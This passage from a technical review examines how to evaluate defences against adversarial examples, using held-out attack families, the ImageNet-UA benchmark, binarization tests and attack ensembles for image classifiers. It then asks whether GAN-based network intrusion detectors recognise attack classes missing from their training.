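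Fixed attacks are still useful as a first check, because a defence that fails them doesn't need a more demanding test. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes them as valuable for establishing a baseline, but says they often miss what a well-resourced attacker would do.

### Adaptive tests can miss things too

Another reply is that an adaptive test is also a finite list of attacks. It too gives only an upper bound on robustness, and the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke show how loose that bound can be. Their designers had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence, without working out which attack their own defence required. If 60% of non-robust defences passed such tests, passing one would raise the 10% in the illustration only to 15%, not to the 51% calculated for a much stricter test.

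Expert attackers can also fall short. When Zimmermann and colleagues ran the improved attacks that had broken the thirteen defences, four of the attacks still missed too many planted examples, so stronger attacks may reduce accuracy further. According to the study of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", adaptive attacks can also contain bugs.

An adaptive attack can still miss adversarial examples, so the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the attack is to find them if they exist. Comparing different attacks can help estimate this. Uesato and colleagues attacked a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 classifier with both PGD and a method that estimates gradients by trying random changes. For only 0.2% of images, the second method succeeded where PGD had failed. Because the two methods search differently, their close agreement is some reason to think that they missed few adversarial examples, though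 both could have missed the same ones.

Testing with attacks gives only an upper bound on a classifier's worst-case accuracy, but a proof can sometimes give a lower bound close to it. For one MNIST classifier with an L∞ budget of 0.3, accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, and the classifier's designers had proved that accuracy would stay at or above 93.32% under any permitted change. The true worst-case accuracy on those test images must lie between the two. The designers had originally reported 96.38% from attacks alone.

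### Why a failure counts for more

The best argument for testing on held-out attacks is that they reveal overfitting. For example, a test on PGD showed that the classifier Liu and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples was overfitted to FGSM. But that test was informative because the classifier failed it, and a pass would have been weaker evidence that the defence generalises.

A failed test produces evidence that anyone can check. Using the attacker's altered images, other people can measure the changes, confirm that the correct labels still apply, and run the defence. If the changes are within the budget, robust accuracy on those test images can't be higher than the accuracy measured on the altered versions, and no later discovery will raise that limit. A pass, however, holds only until somebody finds a better attack. Athalye and colleagues describe the same asymmetry when they say that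 an attacker has to find one way through, while a defender has to show that there is none.

In the illustration, 5 of the 100 robust defences fail the held-out test, and so do 180 of the 900 others. A failure lowers the chance of robustness from 10% to under 3%, while a pass raises it by less than two points. A robust defence can fail only because of a mistake, such as a bug in the test or an attack that broke the rules. Checking the images would catch most such mistakes, and a failure that remained after the check would lower the chance of robustness almost to zero.

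Still, a defence may be useful even if an attack disproves its claimed accuracy, for example by reducing accuracy from 95% to 80%. Tramèr and colleagues stress that some ideas behind the defences they broke might yet improve robustness.

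## How should held-out attacks be chosen and checked?

A test on held-out attacks is most informative when the designer holds out whole attack families and runs each attack at several strengths. The designer also needs evidence that the attacks work against the defence being tested, because otherwise a high score may mean only that the attacks were weak.

### Holding out a family

Suppose a designer trains a CIFAR-10 classifier on PGD images with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Holding out FGSM or BIM would test very little, since both search the same set of images as PGD. A better split separates kinds of change:

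| Use | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Training | PGD in the L∞ norm |
| Tuning | Pixelation |
| Final test | L2 attacks, sparse changes, bending the image, simulated snow and fog |

Designers need separate attacks for tuning because they make many choices besides the training data, such as the length of Defense-GAN's search, a detector's threshold, or which saved version of a network to publish. An attack that guides any of these choices is no longer held out, so the designer should run the final test only after freezing the defence. If the results lead to a redesign, the new version needs a new family of test attacks.

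Attacks in different norms can produce similar images. An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about 0.009, well inside the L∞ training budget of 0.031. An L2 attack that found only such images would add nothing to the L∞ test. Counting how many of the successful held-out images lie outside the training budget would help check for this.

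### Setting the strength

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark called ImageNet-UA for this kind of test. Designers may train on L∞ or L2 attacks, and the benchmark then tests their classifiers on six others:

- L1 limits the sum of the sizes of all the pixel changes.
- Elastic bends the image.
- JPEG alters the frequency values that a JPEG file stores, instead of the pixels.
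- Fog and Snow simulate weather.
- Gabor covers the image with textured noise.

All six attacks optimise their changes to the image so that the classifier makes a mistake. Random snowfall has little effect on a classifier, but the Snow attack adjusts the flakes to cause an error. The optimised flakes were fainter than the random ones but caused more mistakes.

These attacks have no common unit of strength, so there is no obvious way to match an amount of fog to an L1 budget. Testing at a single strength can also mislead. One classifier that Kang and colleagues trained on L2 attacks seemed to resist the Elastic attack when the warping was slight but failed when it was stronger.

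Their solution is to measure strength by how well adversarial training copes with each attack. For an attack A at strength ε, they train classifiers on A itself and record the best accuracy that any of them keeps, written ATA(A, ε). The weakest strength they consider is one that such a specialist withstands almost as well as no attack. The strongest either pushes the specialist below 25% accuracy or produces images that confuse people. Within this range, they pick six strengths whose ATA values are closest to those of the L∞ attack. A classifier M then scores

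$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) calls this score Unforeseen Attack Robustness. A score of 100 means the classifier does as well overall as classifiers trained specifically on that attack, though its accuracy may still be far from 100%.

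### How far adversarial training carried over

Kang and colleagues trained 48 classifiers on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table shows their results for increasing L∞ training budgets, in units of 1/255. The last column gives the average UAR score across the six held-out attacks.

| L∞ training budget | Clean accuracy | UAR on L∞ | Average UAR, held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
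| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to a budget of 4, robustness to L∞ changes and robustness to other changes rise together. Beyond 8, the classifier gets better at resisting L∞ changes but worse at resisting the others. A designer who tested only on L∞ attacks would have chosen a budget of 16 and missed this loss.

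Training on L2 attacks carried over better, with an average of 50.7 on the held-out attacks and a score of 79.6 on L∞. Kang and colleagues then trained on both norms at once, using whichever attack caused the greater loss on each image. This took twice the computation and raised the average only to 50.9, while clean accuracy fell from 76.8% to 68.4%. Other combinations did worse, and training on L∞ and L1 together gave less protection than training on L1 alone at the same strength. Training on more norms therefore does not reliably produce general robustness, and models trained against a single attack still scored above 80 on that attack.

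Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the benchmark in an October 2023 revision. The benchmark now has nineteen attacks, none limited by a norm on the pixels themselves. Eight form the main test, and designers may use the other eleven for tuning. Each attack has three strengths, and people checked that the main subjects of the images were still recognisable at the middle strength. The next table gives accuracy at that strength for three versions of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

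| Attack | No adversarial training | L∞ training | L2 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Wood (overlaid rings) | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Glitch (shifted colour bands) | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Elastic | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Pixel (uneven pixelation) | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Gabor | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
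| Kaleidoscope (overlaid polygons) | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Average of the eight attacks | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, but in this comparison its advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, L∞ training averages 10.4% accuracy and L2 training 10.2%. The averages also obscure how little either protects against an attacker who can choose among the attacks, since Kaleidoscope leaves both models with less than 1% accuracy.

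A classifier can also get a higher average just by being better in general. ConvNeXt-V2, a large modern network, averaged 19.2% without adversarial training, more than either of the adversarially trained ResNet-50s. But its score fell to 0% under the JPEG attack and under ordinary PGD with an L∞ budget of 4/255. A paper that uses this benchmark should report results for each attack separately and compare networks of similar size.

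### What links a training attack to an unforeseen one

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, give a mathematical account of when robustness should carry over from the training attack to a later one. Let S(x) be the images that the training attack may make from an image x, and T(x) those the later attack may make. They call the later attack unforeseen only if T(x) contains all of S(x) and more, so a new algorithm that stays within the old perturbation budget doesn't qualify.

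They split the classifier f into a part h that computes features of the image and a part g that turns the features into class scores. "Variation" is the largest distance that permitted changes can put between two sets of features, averaged over images:

$$\mathcal{V}(h,T) = \mathbb{E}_{x} \max_{x_1, x_2 \in T(x)} \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|_2$$

If L_S and L_T are the expected losses under the worst changes in S and T, then

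$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \le \rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal{V}(h,T)$$

Here σ limits how fast the scores change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss changes with the scores. The unaltered image x belongs to both S(x) and T(x), so the loss under the training attack is at least the loss on x. The distance the unforeseen attack can move the features limits how far its loss can exceed the loss on x. If ρσ is 1 and the variation is 0.2, the unforeseen attack can add at most 0.2 to the loss.

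The designer can't measure variation under an attack that nobody has thought of yet. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an "expansion function" s, which limits variation under the unforeseen attack by variation under the training attack:

$$\mathcal{V}(h,T) \le s\big(\mathcal{V}(h,S)\big)$$

The function s must approach zero as its input does. If such a function exists, making the features vary less under the training attack also lowers the limit on the damage from the unforeseen one. For example, if h is a weighted sum of pixels, doubling an L∞ budget doubles the variation, so s(v) = 2v. Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function also exists between different norms for linear features, provided the features are not vastly more sensitive in some directions than in others.

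For real networks, they have measurements instead of a proof. Across 315 saved versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier, variation under larger or additional L∞ and L2 changes stayed below a fairly shallow straight line. These measurements don't show whether the same holds for snow or fog. They also acknowledge that the bound can be too loose to predict the actual loss.

If training allows no changes to an image x, S(x) contains only x, so variation in training is zero for any network. Variation under an attack can still be large, so no expansion function exists. The theory therefore gives no guarantee for Defense-GAN, a GAN purifier that learns from clean images only.

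### Making the features steadier

Dai and colleagues turn the theory into a training method by adding variation to the loss of ordinary adversarial training:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x_i)} \mathcal{L}(f(x'), y_i) + \lambda \max_{x', x'' \in S(x_i)} \|h(x') - h(x'')\|_2\Big]$$

The second term, called variation regularisation, penalises the largest difference in features between any two permitted versions of an image, and the constant λ sets the term's weight. In the main experiments h is the entire network, so the "features" are its raw class scores.

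The next table gives results for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on L∞ changes of up to 8/255. Each row below the training attack pairs that attack with one other kind of change, and an image counts as correct only if the classifier withstands both.

| Changes allowed in the test | Adversarial training | With variation regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 72.9% |
| Training attack only | 47.5% | 48.8% |
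| L∞ up to 12/255 | 28.1% | 33.7% |
| L2 up to 1 | 24.9% | 24.4% |
| Bending (stAdv) | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Recolouring | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| All of these | 2.5% | 12.6% |

The regulariser helped most against bending, which changes images very differently from the attack used in training. It lowered clean accuracy by ten points, and the classifier still misclassified seven images in eight when the attacker could choose the attack.

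The recolouring row shows how a held-out attack can be badly chosen. Its figures exactly match those for the training attack, so recolouring at this strength fooled the classifier on no image that the L∞ attack had missed. A paper could list recolouring as an unseen attack and report 47.5%, but that result would add no information about the defence.

### Training on what people notice

Perceptual adversarial training, proposed by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi in 2020, is meant to cover many attack families with one attack. It limits changes to an image by LPIPS, a distance that compares the activations two images produce in a neural network. LPIPS matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel norms do. Bending an image slightly changes many pixel values a lot but barely changes what a person sees, so an LPIPS limit can allow it.

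Dai and colleagues report results for this method on CIFAR-10 under the combination of L∞, L2, bending and recolouring attacks. With a perceptual budget of 1, accuracy was 27.8%, and variation regularisation raised it only to 28.8%. With a budget of 0.5, regularisation raised accuracy from 2.1% to 24.9%, while clean accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because the network and the L∞ budget differ.

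The bending and recolouring attacks are only partly new to this classifier because, as Dai and colleagues point out, the perceptual attack already includes a large part of the changes used in such tests. The improvement carried over to ImageNet-UA, a more independent test, but it was small. On a 100-class subset, Kaufmann and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 26.2% for perceptual training and 29.5% with variation regularisation, compared with 22.6% for the best classifier trained on a pixel norm.

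The attack used in training can also be too weak for its own budget. A classifier trained with a perceptual budget of 1 kept only 9.8% accuracy against the strongest perceptual attack at half that budget, even though the training was meant to cover every kind of image in that test.

### The L1 attacks on MagNet

MagNet is a case where a new family exposed a purifier without using any knowledge of it. Carlini and Wagner had already defeated MagNet by training copies of its autoencoders, but their original L2 attack, aimed at the classifier alone, still mostly failed. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, kept the attacker ignorant of MagNet and changed only the measure of size. They used an existing attack called EAD, which minimises

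$$c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \|\delta\|_2^2 + \beta\|\delta\|_1$$

EAD adds the sum of the sizes of all the pixel changes, weighted by β, to the objective of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, so the two attacks are the same when β = 0. At each step, EAD cancels any pixel change no larger than β and shrinks the others by β, which concentrates the changes in fewer pixels.

At its best setting, the L2 attack got past MagNet on 10% of MNIST images and 52% of CIFAR-10 images, while EAD got past it on about 90% and 80%. Lu and colleagues trained their own copy of MagNet and could not reproduce its published results, so the original might have done somewhat better.

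The value of κ, which sets how decisively the attack fools the classifier, made a large difference. Hsu, Lu and colleagues (2018) report MagNet's accuracy on MNIST at several values of κ in *On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information*. The last column shows the results with a GAN-based detector that they added to MagNet.

| κ | Carlini–Wagner L2 | EAD | EAD, with GAN-based detector |
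|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| 5 | 94.6% | 26.6% | 37.4% |
| 15 | 90.0% | 9.7% | 41.8% |
| 40 | 98.5% | 33.1% | 37.9% |

At κ = 0 the adversarial images sit just over the class boundary, and the autoencoder often moves them back. At κ = 40 the changes are large enough for MagNet's detectors to catch more of the images. At values in between, the changes are too large to repair but too small to detect. Testing only at κ = 0 would have missed most of the problem.

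Lu and colleagues chose the best κ after seeing the results, which a truly oblivious attacker couldn't do. But such an attacker would have needed little luck to choose an effective κ, because every value they tried from 5 to 40 left MagNet with at most 33.1% accuracy in this version of the attack.

Trying to strengthen MagNet against the known L2 attack did not reliably help against the new one, EAD. Autoencoders with many more filters resisted the L2 attack better, but EAD's best success rate on MNIST rose from 90.2% to 94.3%. Extra detectors cut that rate to 55.6%.

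The GAN-based detector compares the classifier's outputs before and after an autoencoder processes the image, and uses a class-conditional generator to estimate how much information the two outputs share. It helped on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it added at most three points under EAD. Hsu and colleagues suggest that their generator's poorer images on CIFAR-10 may explain this. They built the detector after the EAD results were known, so EAD was no longer a held-out attack for it, and a fair test of generalisation would have needed another attack family.

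### Signs that an attack has failed

An iterative attack should succeed at least as often as a one-step attack, because it can take the same step and then improve on it. A white-box attack should succeed at least as often as a black-box one, and an attack that can change the input without limit should always succeed. An attack that fails any of these checks is faulty, often because of gradient masking. Published results for Defense-GAN on MNIST fail all three.

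Two more checks need no extra experiments. Accuracy should never rise when the attack budget grows, but it did for the adversarially trained baseline in ATGAN's MNIST tests. Accuracy should also never be higher under attack than on clean images, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged, but it was for ZK-GanDef under DeepFool.

It also helps to plot accuracy against the number of attack steps, adding steps until the curve is flat. Kang and colleagues trained with attacks of 10 steps, or 30 for Elastic, but tested with 200.

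These checks catch only gross failures. An attack with no limit on perturbation size can succeed by making huge changes and still fail to find any adversarial example within 8/255. Designers therefore need to test whether the attack works within the budget their claims cover.

### Planting adversarial examples

The binarization test, which Zimmermann and colleagues designed, supplies this by changing the defence so that every tested image is certain to have an adversarial example. For an image x and a budget ε, it works as follows:

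1. Draw random images well inside the budget and others exactly at its edge.
2. Run them all through the defence up to its last layer, and record the features.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, "inner" and "edge", that labels every one of these images correctly.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its scores have the same range as the original's.
5. Run the original attack, starting from x, and see whether it finds a permitted image that the new classifier labels "edge".

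Since x itself is an "inner" image, every sampled "edge" image is an adversarial example for x. Most of the defence is unchanged, so anything in it that blocks the attack's gradients should still block them. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 0.95.

The test also needs to be suitably difficult. To check this, Zimmermann and colleagues compare the attack with random guessing, using about as many guesses as the attack has steps. If guessing does almost as well, the attack's score means little. Adding "inner" images or moving the new class boundary closer to the "edge" images makes the test harder. They recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds. An attack fails the test if it never reaches that success rate, or reaches it only when random guessing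 does too.

One published evaluation scored 0.04 because of a fault in how it handled batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values using statistics of the images it is processing. The designers had not frozen those statistics, so the model kept changing during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze them and ran PGD for more steps, the score rose to 1.0.

The test has two versions for defences that reject suspicious inputs. The regular version uses planted examples that the detector accepts. The inverted version uses examples that it rejects, and the attack has to find an image that triggers the detector. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version but should not pass both. The original attack on one such defence scored 0.26 and 0.63. An attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99, and cut the defence's accuracy from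 a reported 99% to below 12%.

A bad evaluation can still pass the test. In one case, the designers had set the attack to move images away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test hides this error because the modified classifier gets every starting image right, which makes the predicted and true labels the same.

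GAN purifiers make the test harder to run, because the purifier must stay in place as part of the network that produces the features. If it makes the "inner" and "edge" images nearly identical, no last layer can tell them apart and the tester must skip that image. This could happen often, since random noise is what purifiers remove best, so the tester should report the share of skipped images. A purifier with random starting points may also return different features for the same planted example on different runs. Zimmermann and colleagues say that their test may be hard or impossible to adapt to classifiers based on generative models. Alirezaei and Tasdizen's classifier is of this kind, since it chooses the class whose generated image fits best.

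### Attack ensembles in 2026

Running several attacks and keeping the best result for each image guards against the failure of any one of them. AutoAttack does this at a single budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) instead combines attacks that look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. One run then estimates accuracy at every budget, because an image whose smallest known adversarial change has size 0.7 counts as correct at a budget of 0.6 and wrong at 0.8.

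They measured compute in queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the model as one. A simple procedure gave each batch of queries to whichever attack improved the results most per query, for totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. They chose the attack ensembles using 17 defences and tested them on 13 others, so the defences were held out rather than the attacks.

Each ensemble was judged by how close it came to the combined result of all the attacks in the collection. At 12,000 queries, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 held-out defences in L1, 12 in L2 and 10 in L∞. The differences in L∞ were mostly below one percentage point, so AutoAttack remains a good check for that norm. The ensembles also cover L0, which AutoAttack does not.

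Looking at all perturbation budgets is especially important when comparing defences. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five ranking places. A GAN-based defence that ranks first at one budget may therefore fall behind others when the budget changes.

These ensembles were built to test adversarially trained classifiers and would need additions to test a purifier. All their attacks use gradients, so masked gradients could make them all fail. AutoAttack includes one attack that doesn't need gradients.

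Computing time is another obstacle. A budget of 12,000 queries allows about 6,000 forward passes, and Defense-GAN originally took two-thirds of a second to clean an image. At that speed, the forward passes alone would take more than an hour per image.

### A reporting checklist for GAN-based defences

- State the norms, the budgets and what the attacker knows about the classifier, the generator and any random choices.
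- List every attack that influenced training or tuning, including the choice of search length, restarts and rejection thresholds.
- For each held-out attack, say in which respect it is new, and report several strengths.
- Give accuracy for each attack separately and with each image scored by its worst attack, along with clean accuracy and the share of clean images rejected.
- Attack the complete system, with exact gradients through the purifier where possible, averaging over its randomness. Add a gradient-free attack and a transfer attack made on a copy of the whole defence.
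- Show that iterative attacks beat one-step ones, that white-box attacks beat black-box ones, that unlimited changes always succeed, and that more steps no longer lower accuracy.
- Report the binarization score, the score of random guessing and the share of images skipped, or explain why the test doesn't fit.
- Compare the defence with PGD adversarial training on the same network, under attacks of equal strength.
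- Publish the code, the trained models and the adversarial images.

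## Do GAN-based intrusion detectors recognise new attacks?

Intrusion detectors trained with a GAN can often catch disguised versions of attacks they were trained on, but there is little evidence that they recognise new kinds of attack. Few published tests measure the two abilities separately. A November 2026 study did so for detectors without GANs, which caught at least 90% of disguised attacks but on average only 23% to 76% of attacks from a class missing from their training.

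### Three meanings of "new"

An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic for attacks. *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Liu, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. A signature-based system compares traffic with known attack patterns, so it misses attacks that match none of them. An anomaly-based system learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it. It can catch unknown attacks in principle, but may raise more false alarms when normal behaviour changes. Machine learning is appealing here largely because it might catch attacks that signatures miss, so claims of detecting "novel" or "zero-day" attacks are common.

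In ordinary security usage, a zero-day attack exploits a software flaw that nobody has patched yet. Research on detectors uses the phrase more loosely. Suppose a detector has learned from password guessing and port scans (probes for open entry points) on one company's network. Several things could then be new to it:

- a new class of malicious traffic, such as a flood of requests that overloads a server;
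- a new disguise for a known class, such as a port scan with padded packets and longer pauses;
- familiar traffic on another company's network, where normal use looks different.

Many detectors read a table of flows, in which each row describes one connection by features such as its duration, packet count and byte count. An attacker creates an adversarial example by changing these numbers until the detector labels a malicious flow as harmless.

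Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, points out that some papers call new disguises for known attacks "zero-day" attacks, while others make synthetic "new" attacks out of known ones. Researchers may be tempted to use these substitutes because real examples of unknown attacks are scarce by definition. A disguised port scan stays close to the original scan, but a new class of traffic may look nothing like it.

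### What the GAN does

*Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a review since extended to June 2026, sorts 289 publications by what the GAN is mainly used for. In 44 of them, it creates extra training data, mostly for rare classes. For example, only about 50 of the 126,000 training records in NSL-KDD, a widely used dataset, are "user-to-root" attacks, in which someone with an ordinary account takes full control of a machine. A GAN can produce thousands more, but it learns them from those 50 records, so they add variety within a known class and provide no information about classes that are missing.

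In 21 publications, the GAN generates disguised traffic or other difficult cases for testing and retraining the detector. In another 200, it helps detect attacks. For example, a GAN trained on normal traffic can score a flow by how poorly it reconstructs that flow, much as MagNet does with images. This method needs no examples of attacks, but a model that is too flexible may also reconstruct attacks well.

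Only 10 of the 289 publications are mainly about unknown or changing threats, and 179 of the 200 detection papers name no specific threat. It is also often unclear how much the GAN contributes, since only 31 of the 231 publications with original experiments measured the effect of individual components by removing or replacing them.

### An ensemble that trained on its test attacks

Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that their defence detected 87.55% of GAN-disguised attacks on NSL-KDD and 91.24% on UNSW-NB15, a dataset from 2015.

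Soltani and colleagues' GAN splits a malicious record into features an attacker could change and features that must stay fixed. The generator takes the changeable features with added noise and returns new values, which are rejoined to the fixed ones. A discriminator learns to tell the resulting record from harmless traffic, helped by three simpler classifiers that vote alongside it. The researchers also disguised malicious records with FGSM, using the gradients of a small neural network.

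The defence has two layers. Seven classifiers each classify the record, and an eighth combines their outputs. A record classified as harmless then goes to an autoencoder trained only on harmless traffic, which can reverse that classification if it reconstructs the record badly.

Soltani and colleagues added disguised records from both the GAN and FGSM to the first layer's training set. They also describe testing a model trained on one method against records from the other, but give no separate results for this test. The two headline figures are therefore not evidence that the ensemble can detect a kind of disguise it was not trained on. The attacks were also oblivious, meaning that neither method used the finished defence to make its disguises.

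On UNSW-NB15, a simple nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a record according to the most similar training records, did better than the ensemble under GAN attack. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, was 82.0, against 79.8 for the ensemble. On NSL-KDD the ensemble led by 77.2 to 76.3. The comparison should have favoured the ensemble, because the other classifiers had trained only on undisguised traffic.

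The ensemble's F1 score on NSL-KDD was higher on traffic altered with FGSM (89.2) than on unmodified traffic (84.2). A different mix of records might explain this, but FGSM may also have left patterns that made the altered records easier to recognise.

Soltani and colleagues also measured what each component added. On NSL-KDD, training on disguised traffic raised the full system's detection rate from 77.8% to 93.0%. Adding the autoencoder to a first layer that already had this training raised the detection rate by only 2.7 points on NSL-KDD and 0.2 points on UNSW-NB15. The autoencoder is the only component that wasn't trained on attacks, so it should be the most likely to catch new ones, but it contributed little here.

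### The same eight attacks in training and testing

A September 2026 study, *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026), used more attacks and more data, but had the same limitation. Its 6.3 million flows came from NF-UQ-NIDS, which merges several datasets into one format and covers twenty categories of malicious traffic. The attacker can't see the target detector, so they use a substitute neural network to disguise records. Alatawi disguised the records with eight methods, including FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, JSMA and two versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack, then tested fourteen other detectors on the same disguised records.

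The disguises transferred well. On average, the fifteen models, including the substitute, detected 87% of malicious records before the test included disguised ones and 67% after. PGD, FGSM and DeepFool were the most effective attacks, with median success rates between 82% and 88%.

Alatawi's defence, which doesn't use a GAN, is an ensemble of decision trees that sorts flows into "normal", "attack" and "adversarial". Its training set included about 821,000 disguised flows, and its test set included another 205,000. The average success rate of the attacks fell to 3%, from a starting point that the paper gives as 41% in one place and 56% in another. Seven of the eight attack methods never succeeded, but ZOO, which estimates gradients by querying a model, still succeeded 27% of the time. An attacker who could choose among the eight would pick ZOO, so 27% is more relevant than the 3% average.

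All eight methods had also supplied training data, made on the same substitute network. Alatawi trained a second model to identify the method behind each adversarial example, and it was right 97% of the time, with almost no errors on FGSM, PGD, DeepFool or ZOO. Each method evidently leaves a recognisable pattern in the data. The ensemble may have learned those patterns, which can be enough for a very good score, but a ninth method might not produce them. Alatawi therefore limits the result to the attacks tested and leaves unseen methods to future work.

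### Holding out a class of traffic

Mu, Shi and Dogan came closer to testing the zero-day claim with a GAN in *A Novel Solution for Zero-Day Attack Detection in IDS* (2026). They built three variants of the Wasserstein GAN to add synthetic records to NSL-KDD. In one experiment, they trained the GANs and the detectors without any "remote-to-local" attacks, in which an outsider gains access to a machine, and then tested the detectors on those attacks.

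Remote-to-local attacks had to be left out of the GAN's training data as well as the detector's, because the GAN could otherwise have reproduced them in the synthetic records used to train the detector. Mu and colleagues conclude that their GANs improve zero-day detection, but acknowledge that adding synthetic data is not the same as discovering a true zero-day attack. The experiment held out only one class from an old dataset, so it can't show whether the benefit extends to other classes.

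Zaro held out each of six classes in turn and compared the results with tests on disguised traffic. The original plan was to use disguised attacks as a stand-in for unknown ones, and to use the held-out classes only to check whether the stand-in worked. It did not, and the paper became a report of that failure.

Zaro trained four detectors on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, which contains five days of recorded traffic. Two of them, a random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees. The other two are a small convolutional network and a transformer adapted to tables. Zaro set each detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag about 1% of harmless flows.

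Zaro disguised a known attack by changing up to 42 of the 82 features, all of which an attacker could influence, such as the size and timing of the attacker's own packets. The methods included PGD, with and without access to the model, and searches that query the detector's score. The largest perturbation budget in the main comparison, 0.2, lets an attacker roughly double a typical feature's value. The table gives the share of malicious flows detected.

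| Detector | Known classes, worst disguise | Held-out DoS | Held-out DDoS | Held-out port scans | Held-out password guessing | Average of six held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 98.8% | 100.0% | 48.1% | 57.3% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 97.9% | 100.0% | 9.7% | 4.2% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 4.3% | 100.0% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 3.8% | 100.0% | 6.9% | 2.3% | 22.8% |

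DoS (denial of service) attacks overload a machine, and DDoS attacks do so from many sources at once. Every detector caught DDoS without having trained on it, probably because the training set includes similar DoS traffic. The training set has nothing as similar to port scans or password guessing, and most detectors missed nearly all of them. In an earlier study by Sarhan and colleagues, which Zaro cites, detectors caught most unseen attack classes but also failed on some whose features differed markedly from the training attacks.

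Weak disguises do not explain the gap. For the two tree-based detectors, Zaro used an exact search that can prove that no permitted disguise would hide a given flow. At a budget of 0.2, it proved that the random forest would detect at least 99.8% of the tested flows, whatever permitted changes an attacker made. Yet the random forest missed about half of the port scans when they were new to it.

Results for a held-out class also varied greatly between training runs. The transformer detected 88.2% of held-out botnet flows in one of its five runs and none in the other four, so a paper that reported only one run could have shown either a high detection rate or no detection at all.

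Detectors trained only on harmless traffic did worse on average. An autoencoder caught 4.6% of flows from the six classes, and an isolation forest caught 10.5%. An isolation forest looks for records that are easy to separate from the rest. Harmless traffic includes many unusual flows, and an attack has to look stranger than almost all of them to stand out. A GAN that scores flows by reconstruction error could easily have the same problem, although Zaro didn't test one.

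The same pattern appeared on a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018: the random forest detected 99.8% of disguised attacks and 83.3% of held-out ones, while the convolutional network detected 96.3% and 28.5%. Retraining on GAN-made disguises might improve detection of disguised attacks, but these results give little reason to expect it to improve detection of held-out ones.

### Flows that no network could produce

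Almost any small change to an image gives another valid image, but a flow record has to obey rules. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives simple examples: durations and packet counts can't be negative, and the protocol field must hold one of the allowed codes. Other rules link features. The bytes per second must equal the total bytes divided by the duration, so an attack that changes only one of these numbers produces a record of a connection that could not have happened.

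*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that up to 80.3% of adversarial examples broke rules of this kind. Enforcing the rules reduced the severity of most attacks by between 52% and almost 100%. Alatawi changed features without checking whether real packets could produce them. Nassiri and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, and they treat their results as evidence of weaknesses in the model, not as proof that every attack could run on a real network.

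Impossible flows in a test set can make a detector look weaker than it is, because the test penalises it for missing traffic that no attacker could send. But if the training set also contains impossible flows, the detector may learn to recognise them by the rules they break, and then look stronger than it would against an attacker who follows those rules.

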